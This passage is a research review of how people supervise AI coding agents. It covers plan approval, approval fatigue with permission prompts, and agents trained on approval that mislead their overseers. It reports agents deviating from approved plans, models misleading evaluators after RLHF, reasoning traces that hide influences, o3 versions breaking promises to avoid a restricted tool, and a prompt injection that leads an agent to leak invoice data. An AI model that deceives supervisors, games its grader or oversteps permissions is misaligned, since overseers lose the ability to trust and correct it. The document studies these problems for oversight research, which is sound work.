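Approving a plan gives the supervisor control only if the agent then follows it. Some people rely heavily on the agent to do so. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues that they barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen it in the plan. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also treated plans as stand-ins for the agent's work.

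Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 approved plans and traced 51 requests that developers had added during review. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the plans made with ordinary plan mode. In six of the seven failures with ordinary plan mode, the agents never did the requested tests, final checks or delivery in stages. In the seventh, a developer wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one. The agent created the shared module from the plan, used it in one place, and edited the others individually.

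Waypoint's better record may be due as much to how the agent carried out the plan as to the review. With Waypoint, the agent had instructions to run each acceptance check and record the result, but in ordinary plan mode it did not. The two sets of requests also differed, so the researchers present the counts only as a description.

The software tests could not show whether any of this mattered, because all 32 implementations passed every test, as did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. The tests covered the database and server but not what users see, so one agent passed even though it stopped after the server work and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

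Other research finds larger departures from plans. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis by Liu and colleagues (2026) of 16,991 coding-agent runs, in which the agents frequently departed from the plans they were given. Suitable plans helped the agents resolve software issues, but poor plans led to worse results than having no explicit plan.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then work from them one action at a time. A run counted as following the plan if every step that could be checked appeared in the right order, even with other actions in between. Depending on the model, 12–25% of runs met this standard on coding problems, 22–27% on simulated household tasks, and 28–45% and 42–68% on two sets of web tasks. Agents followed longer plans less often. On the coding problems, they followed 13–26% of plans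 with four or five steps, but only 4–16% of those with six or seven.

These percentages are rough, because following a plan is hard to define. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the automatic checker's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, and the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35. A supervisor comparing a finished job with its plan may therefore struggle to tell whether the agent followed the plan.

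Agents follow a plan much more reliably when it specifies their next choice. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) chose points in customer-service and office tasks where an agent could usefully read either of two records first. They gave it a plan that put record A first, a plan that put record B first, or no plan. In one group of shopping tasks, a model read A first 91% of the time with the A-first plan, 85% with no plan, and less than 1% with the B-first plan. Removing the A-first plan lowered the rate by only six points because the model already tended to start with A, while reversing the plan's order lowered it by 91 points.

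Something similar probably happens in plan review. An agent's own plan mostly describes what it would have done anyway, so approving it changes little, while editing it can change a great deal. An agent's habits can also depend on incidental details, such as the order of a list. When Li and colleagues reversed a list of a customer's orders or reservations, the share of runs in which models without a plan chose the same record first fell by 63 to 98 percentage points. With a plan, the models followed its priority almost every time in either order.

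Following a plan doesn't always improve results. Over complete tasks, the same kind of plan changed success rates by between −19 and +8 percentage points compared with no plan, and none of the customer-service differences was statistically clear. Oota and colleagues built a program that made agents carry out a plan without revising it. On the household tasks, this raised success from 48% to 56% for one model, from 54% to 55% for another and from 15% to 52% for the third. The best method for the two stronger models was to try several plans and keep the most promising attempt, which succeeded 92% and 80% of the time. A supervisor who has approved one plan would have to give up some control to get that benefit.

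### Plans that people prefer

People can also approve the wrong plan because they like it better. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur and colleagues, 2025), cited by Felder and colleagues, found that people do not reliably prefer the plans that help them carry out a task. In Felder and colleagues' own study, developers found Waypoint's plans more satisfying and more complete, but not significantly more correct.

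Language models that judge plans have a similar weakness. Oota and colleagues had one rate the household plans, and its ratings hardly predicted success, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. The method that tried several plans got the lowest ratings and the best results. In the study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, expert ratings had a stronger correlation with success, at 0.40. But those experts already knew the correct sequence of actions, and the assistant translated each step of the plan directly into an action. A supervisor usually has neither advantage. An agent that learns from plan reviews should therefore also learn from how the work turned out, because an agent trained only on approvals could learn to write plans that appeal to reviewers whether or not they work.

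## Repeated approval and the supervisor's attention

After a developer approves a plan, the agent may still ask permission for dozens of separate commands while it works. People then tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*.

The problem predates language models, and the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, mainly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring. In a passage quoted in the article *Ironies of automation* (2020), she cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Operators also get worse at taking over, because the automation leaves them little chance to practise.

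A permission prompt makes the agent wait for an answer, but it does not ensure that the person is monitoring the agent, because they can answer without reading. When almost every command is harmless, approving is almost always right, and the person gets no signal that they have stopped checking.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people probably read requests less carefully than the figures suggest.

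Reading a prompt doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for an informed decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

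### The Claude Code figures

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most commands are probably safe, and an attentive user would approve those too, so the 97% alone does not show carelessness. Users' settings are better evidence of how closely they supervise the agent. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users let the agent run any shell command without asking. Another 43% had given it free use of a program such as Python, which in practice allows nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

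Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see whether people notice a dangerous command. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that has since replaced most of these prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

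If every tester who read the dangerous command rejected it, only about one in seven read it. But some testers may have read it and approved it anyway, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Developers might be more careful with code they care about, though they might also be more hurried.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% could be because fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product when it published the study. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in real work. The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, but establishing fatigue as the cause would require testing the same people on several planted commands.

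### What an approval is worth

These figures give a rough idea of how much an approval says about a command's safety. Suppose people reject 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of ordinary ones. By Bayes' rule,

- an approval multiplies the odds that the command was dangerous by 0.864 / 0.97, or about 0.89;
- a rejection multiplies them by 0.136 / 0.03, or about 4.5.

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an approval lowers the chance that a given command is dangerous to about 0.9 in 1,000, while a rejection raises it to 4.5 in 1,000. After 50 prompts, when people reject only 5% of dangerous commands, an approval multiplies the odds of danger by 0.98 and a rejection by 1.7, so an approval provides almost no information. Even if half of all commands were dangerous, an answer at the average rates would provide only 0.03 bits of information about whether a command was dangerous.

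The two rates come from different groups. The 13.6% describes paid testers, while the 3% describes Claude Code's users, whose commands presumably included a few dangerous ones. This difference matters a good deal for rejections. If the testers would have rejected only 1% of ordinary commands, a rejection would multiply the odds that a command is dangerous by 13.6. The multiplier for an approval would only fall from 0.89 to 0.87, because approval is weak evidence of safety when people approve most dangerous commands.

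### Why people reject more plans than commands

Plans are rarer than commands, so people may pay fresher attention to each one. The drop in the testers' rejections fits this explanation, and so does an account that a practitioner gave Felder and colleagues. After confirming so many times, the practitioner had got used to answering "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" rather than talking the plan through.

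Plans are also easier to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that a plan describes the intended changes in ordinary language, whereas most permission prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

Or plans may be wrong more often in ways that users notice. A request for a new feature leaves many choices open, so the agent has to guess what the user would want, which it doesn't have to do when it runs the tests. Users may also reject a plan just to get a revision, in which case the 39% would partly reflect how people converse with the agent. Plans aren't always rejected this often, however. Atlassian's engineers approved 82% of theirs.

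Anthropic's data do not show which of these explanations accounts for the gap. If rarity matters most, agents should ask less often, and if readability matters most, designers should rewrite the prompts. If plans are simply worse than commands, the gap is not evidence about attention. Researchers could test these explanations by planting equally serious faults in plans and commands and varying how often people see each.

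*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on readability. It describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary.

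Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. There were four displays, with 20 volunteers for each. The last column shows how an approval changed the odds that a request was unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time (seconds) | Effect of an approval on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 | × 0.60 |
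| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 | × 0.48 |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 | × 0.37 |
| The same information, organised around the action's overall consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 | × 0.28 |

Here both rates come from the same people. Better prompts made approvals more than twice as informative, while a rejection multiplied the odds by five to six whichever display was used. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the reduction relative to the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

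The volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. They answered only 12 requests and found something wrong with many of them, so they had good reason to keep looking. They may not stay as careful through a day in which 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless. At these speeds, 50 requests would take about 28 minutes with the fuller display and 14 with the short description, so a designer who wants people to read more at each request probably has to show them fewer requests.

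### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

The tester study covers single sessions. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewing changes over months, using pull requests, which are proposed edits that a reviewer examines before they join a shared body of code. It compares the earlier and later halves of the review records of 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

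The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

Greater leniency among reviewers does not explain this, because approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects, from 38% in January 2025 to 29% in June. The agents' changes did not get shorter either. The remaining alternative is that the agents improved, as all of them received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues tried to separate a reviewer's growing experience from the passing of time, and found that approval tracked experience. This is only weak evidence against that alternative, because each reviewer gains experience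 as time passes.

Yu and colleagues interpret the fall in comments as a sign of habit. They argue that a reviewer who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. But line comments often point out problems, so even a diligent reviewer would leave fewer of them on better code. The median review delay also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue was longer and not because reviewers read more carefully. Without a measure of code quality, the study cannot show that reviewers were letting more mistakes through.

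### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents damage the abilities their supervisors need. A supervisor has to use the agent for their own work while also approving its actions, checking its results and foreseeing the consequences, and the material arrives faster than anyone can read it. Routine decisions encourage quick judgements, and people don't easily switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task. The agent also does the work that would have kept up the supervisor's skills, and a beginner may never acquire them. Supervisors are then least prepared for the rare, difficult failures that most need a person.

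This argument combines two kinds of decline. Fatigue sets in over a session and should pass with rest, and the tester study and practitioners' accounts both suggest that it occurs. Loss of skill takes months or years, and the evidence for it is less direct. Much of that evidence comes from self-reports, older research on automation, and studies of other uses of AI, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A direct test of skill loss would have to measure how well the same people find agents' mistakes before and after supervising agents for a long time.

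Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This shows that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but people may still be able to learn to do it.

Another reply is that too many trivial requests cause the harm, so fewer and better-chosen ones would preserve the supervisor's judgement. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree, and recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need it. But this addresses fatigue better than loss of skill, because a supervisor who answers two important questions a day will be fresher for each yet get even less practice than one who follows the work closely. The paper therefore also proposes that supervisors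 regularly do the underlying task without AI, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work.

It also recommends *canaries*, known errors that an organisation plants in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Anthropic's dangerous command was in effect a canary. Organisations could use missed canaries to decide when someone needs a break or retraining, and would learn much more from them than from approval rates. However, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to measure performance.

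### Asking less often

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, and found that requesting approval for 64–72% of actions was safer than requesting it for all of them. That result depends on the assumed pattern of fatigue, and an experiment with people was less encouraging.

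Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participants. A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

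| | Asked about every action | Model screens actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent on decisions (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |

Screening out harmless actions did not make people more careful with the rest. But the participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so they had little time to tire. The experiment is therefore better evidence about short tasks than about a working day.

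Standing rules did worse. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted, and then they usually approved. Selection explains part of the high approval rate, because "never" rules had already blocked 31 actions that participants would probably have denied. If they had been asked about those 31 and denied them all, the group's approval rate would still have been 58%. Setting rules may have made people feel already protected. Yan also recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

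Asking for approval less often can remove protection without improving the supervisor's judgement of the remaining requests. Permanent approvals carry the same danger because they widen what an agent can do in ways the supervisor may not notice. Letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage, avoids this only if someone has set the sandbox up correctly.

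A better way to choose which actions need approval is by their stakes and how easily someone could undo them. Under the earlier rule for deciding whether to ask, the agent weighs a question's value against its burden. Fatigue adds to that burden, since every trivial question makes the next answer less reliable. People seem to sort requests in this way too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. Claude Code's automatic mode similarly lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project freely, because developers can review and reverse the edits. Anthropic says the mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

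This advice is sensible, but none of these studies tested whether people catch more dangerous actions when an agent asks only about irreversible ones. Classifying each action separately would also miss cases like the invoice file, where a routine email completes something the user had forbidden. To judge the stakes correctly, the system would have to track where the file's contents came from.

### Grouping requests and using the wait

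An agent can also finish several related steps and ask about them together. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. Frequent checks take up the person's time, but with infrequent ones the agent may build on a mistake and have to redo the work.

In a simplified version of the problem, where the person always notices a mistake at the next check and the agent repeats everything from the faulty step onwards, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

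√(2 × time to check / (chance of a mistake per step × time per step)).

Suppose a task has 30 steps of 20 seconds each, a 2% chance of a mistake at each step, and checks that take 20 seconds. Checking every ten steps then adds the least time, about two minutes including rework. Checking every step would add about ten minutes, and checking only at the end about three and a half. If people notice less as checks accumulate, the case against checking every step is even stronger.

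Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, checking the work either at intermediate points chosen by a fuller model or only at the end. The intermediate checks cut task completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. This supports grouped checks over a single late one. The study did not compare them with a prompt for every action, the practice that causes approval fatigue, although one person in an earlier round of interviews said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

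Grouping checks leaves the supervisor waiting between them while the agent works. Of the 12 daily users whom Pu and colleagues interviewed, 11 switched to other work during these waits and seven turned to their phones or social media. Many lost concentration, but staying to watch felt like a waste of time. Sidecar, the second chat window that lists decisions the agent has made on its own, gives people something relevant to review while they wait. People who used it switched away less and felt their attention was less fragmented.

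A supervisor can look at these decisions when they choose to without holding up the agent, so they don't have to press a button just to get the work moving again. The interviewees asked for help that stayed in the background, and one pointed out that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system". Pu and colleagues cite research suggesting that short breaks help people sustain their attention, and Sidecar raised its users' mental workload. A tool that fills every wait with decisions to review could therefore take away the rest a supervisor needs before the next important request.

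## Explanations shaped by the wish for approval

A busy supervisor relies heavily on what the agent says about its plans. When the two share goals, an honest explanation helps the agent, because a better-informed supervisor makes decisions that benefit both. But developers often train agents on people's approval. An agent rewarded when people accept its proposals benefits from any explanation that persuades them, whether or not it is true.

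### When an explanation tells the supervisor nothing

Suppose a scout has found one of two routes. Route A would save 10 minutes and route B would lose 20, but they look the same on the commander's map. Only the scout knows which one it has found, and 60% of the time it is route A. A commander who accepted every proposal would lose two minutes on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), so a commander who knows nothing more should reject them all.

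A scout that shares the commander's goals says "this route saves time" only about route A. If the scout instead earns a point for every acceptance, and that sentence makes the commander more likely to accept, the scout should also say it about route B. The commander then hears it every time, so the chance of route A stays at 60%. A more convincing sentence would not help, because the scout would use it for both routes as well.

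| | Shared goals | Rewarded for approval, and the commander knows | Rewarded for approval, and the commander trusts the scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of route A after "this route saves time" | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Proposals accepted | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Average minutes saved per proposal | 6 | 0 | −2 |

The scout also does badly if the commander knows about its reward, because it then wins no approvals. It would gain by promising to be honest, but the commander could not check the promise.

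Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that nobody can verify and that senders lose nothing by sending. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. It shows that the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and that messages can be more informative when the two have more similar preferences. According to *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024), the sender can reveal everything if both want the same thing, but the messages convey nothing if the receiver can only accept or reject and the sender always wants acceptance.

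Many agents probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose an agent knows how long a search should last, and every time from 0 to 100 minutes is equally likely. The supervisor wants to allow exactly the right time, the agent wants ten minutes more, and for both of them the loss grows with the square of the error. The supervisor can't trust exact figures, because the agent would inflate them. The agent can credibly say only whether the right time is under or over 30 minutes, and the supervisor then allows 15 or 65 minutes. When the right time is exactly 30, the agent wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to lie about whether the right time is above or below 30. An agent that wanted only one extra minute could credibly distinguish seven ranges, while one that wanted 25 extra minutes could convey nothing.

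An agent that wants only approval may still be honest about which of two plans is better, as long as it doesn't care which one the supervisor accepts. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds by saying which of two goods is worth more to the buyer. This is another reason to show plans side by side. But if one plan were slightly easier for the agent to carry out, the agent would have a reason to recommend that plan every time.

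*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments in which human senders conveyed less information as their preferences diverged from the receivers', but consistently more than this theory predicts. A supervisor can't assume that an agent trained to win approval will be as honest as these people were.

### The scouts' satisfaction scores

The scouts have a mild form of this incentive, because the commander's satisfaction scores influence how they word their explanations. Yuan and colleagues limited the risk by keeping the scores out of the value weights and the choice of plan. The templates limit it further, because the explainer can choose which forecast benefits to mention but can't make one up.

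The explainer can still learn to leave out drawbacks if commanders give higher scores to explanations that mention none. A commander may then accept a route they would otherwise have rejected. The scouts learn from that acceptance as they would from any other, so the scores can indirectly affect the value weights. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether this happened. It probably mattered little in a single short game, but it could matter more for an agent that works with the same person for months.

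### Language models trained on approval

Language models can mislead more freely because they write their own explanations. Developers often train them by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People judge a language model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements, and training adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

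Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to detect. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly relied on simple tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

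| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' outputs were hardly more correct after training, but evaluators approved far more of the wrong ones. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they had not become careless. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model's faulty code was harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

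Later work has cast doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could not recognise a correct answer. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and training could reward it only for sounding correct.

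Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the rewards rose. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the rewards rose. They reran only this one setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming experiment had a milder version of this flaw, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

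Wen and colleagues replied that limited information makes the evaluation realistic, since people rarely have time to read everything. That justifies withholding the passage from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the model that has to answer. Their figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they show what can happen when a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A supervisor who approves a plan without seeing the code behind it may be in the same position. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from their users, which is the same kind of feedback an agent gets when it learns from its supervisor's verdicts.

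### Whether stated reasoning shows what drove an answer

A supervisor could look for signs of this in the model's reasoning trace. To test whether traces are *faithful*, meaning they reflect what led to the answer, researchers often add a misleading hint to a question. If the model follows the hint, they check whether the trace mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

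In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. They least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%). These rates also depend on how acknowledgment is judged. Three automatic methods gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same cases.

The answer that a supervisor reads can leave out even more. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared traces with visible answers in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint. In 55.4%, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5%, and in 11.8% neither contained such words. The method is crude because it counts any use of words such as "source" or "pattern". Some models might also have chosen the same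 wrong answer without a hint. But these problems don't easily explain a difference as large as that between 55.4% and 0.5%.

Answering an exam question that contains a hint is very different from trying to please a supervisor. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the second by giving 15 models clues about what a user believed. In one scenario, the user asks about a county vote on resettling refugees, and the model can infer the user's politics from a profile or emails. When a model's answer matched the user's beliefs, the researchers checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned tailoring the answer to them.

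All 15 models were less likely to say they had fitted their answer to a preference when the clue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's own message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They were also less likely to say so when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. This matters for agents that read their supervisor's files, because they could learn what the supervisor likes to hear and fit their recommendations to it without saying so.

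A trace can omit a cue without being unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work by Zaman and Srivastava suggesting that a trace may be incomplete because the model had a limited reasoning budget. Supervisors still face much the same practical problem, since the missing influence may be the one they needed to know about.

### Models that side with their grader

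Since a trace may not show whether a model is seeking approval, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this through behaviour. They took two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, rewards. One set said that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then measured

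grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it.

If the gap is large and positive, the model is following the grader and not the leadership. To test the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which one each model had learned to please.

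They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish the work without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the rates of broken promises:

| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
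| Model believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| **Grader gap (percentage points)** | **16** | **78** |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A supervisor who tested such a model for honesty might see good behaviour that would disappear once the model believed the supervisor rewarded something else.

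Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average grader gap also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. These results come from one training run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Højmark and colleagues also measured what models did, not how they explained it. A model that breaks promises to please its grader seems likely to slant its explanations to please a supervisor too, but this experiment did not test that.

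### Judging outcomes instead of proposals

One remedy is to reward the agent for how its advice turns out, which the supervisor can judge afterwards. When the supervisor approves advice beforehand, the approval depends on what they expect to happen, and the agent can influence that expectation by exaggerating.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other on ratings given only after a simulation had shown what the shopper would buy and whether it met their needs. Another language model simulated both the shoppers and the raters during training. Two hundred people then used one of the two chatbots to choose products whose features they couldn't see.

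| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings were almost equal, so a company that looked only at those ratings would not have noticed that one chatbot was harming its customers. In one example, that chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

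This is good evidence that later judgements can help, but the outcome was unusually easy to judge because each product either met a stated requirement or didn't. A flaw in a software plan might stay hidden for a year, and the supervisor would not see how the rejected plans would have turned out. Liang and colleagues suggest that complex, multi-stage work will need more adaptive simulations. Later judgement also can't undo an irreversible mistake, so it can complement approval before the agent acts but not replace it.

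### Claims that the supervisor can check

A second remedy is to require proof. If a scout with route A can show a time-stamped survey that a scout with route B could not produce, the commander can accept only routes that come with one. The average saving returns to six minutes, even if the scout cares only about approval. If only half of the A routes have surveys, it falls to three minutes, because the commander should still reject every route without one.

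The experiments covered earlier found that people rely less on wrong advice when they can easily check it, but those experiments did not train the adviser to get past the checks. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people could test every program, yet they still accepted faulty programs from the trained model more often. Its training had rewarded it for passing simple tests, the kind people tended to write. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's work improved and misled people much less often. Checks are therefore safer when they cover the whole requirement, or at least when the agent can't predict which part they will cover.

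### Evidence that the agent did not write

The supervisor can also use evidence from elsewhere, such as records of the files an agent opened, the results its tools returned, or a second agent's report. In theory, a second report can restore honesty even if both agents want approval. If the commander rejects a route whenever two scouts disagree about it, neither scout can gain by lying alone. But both would gain by lying together, and two copies of the same model may well make the same false claim without coordinating. The general argument for two senders that Wolitzky presents is theoretical, so it doesn't show how trained agents would behave.

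Reasoning traces are a weaker form of this evidence because the agent still writes them, although the supervisor may not be their intended reader and Young found that they reveal more than answers do. Gema and colleagues had two other language models look for answers that had adopted a user's preference. Access to the trace detectably helped the more recent model only when the clue was in the user's message. When the clue came from a tool, a record of the tool's output would at least show the supervisor what the agent had read, whether or not the trace mentioned it.

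Researchers have also tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues adapted a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. The detector did little better than guessing on their own programming model, which had learned to mislead people without being instructed to. Success on deliberately built examples is therefore weak evidence that a detector would work on an agent that learned to mislead its supervisor by seeking approval.
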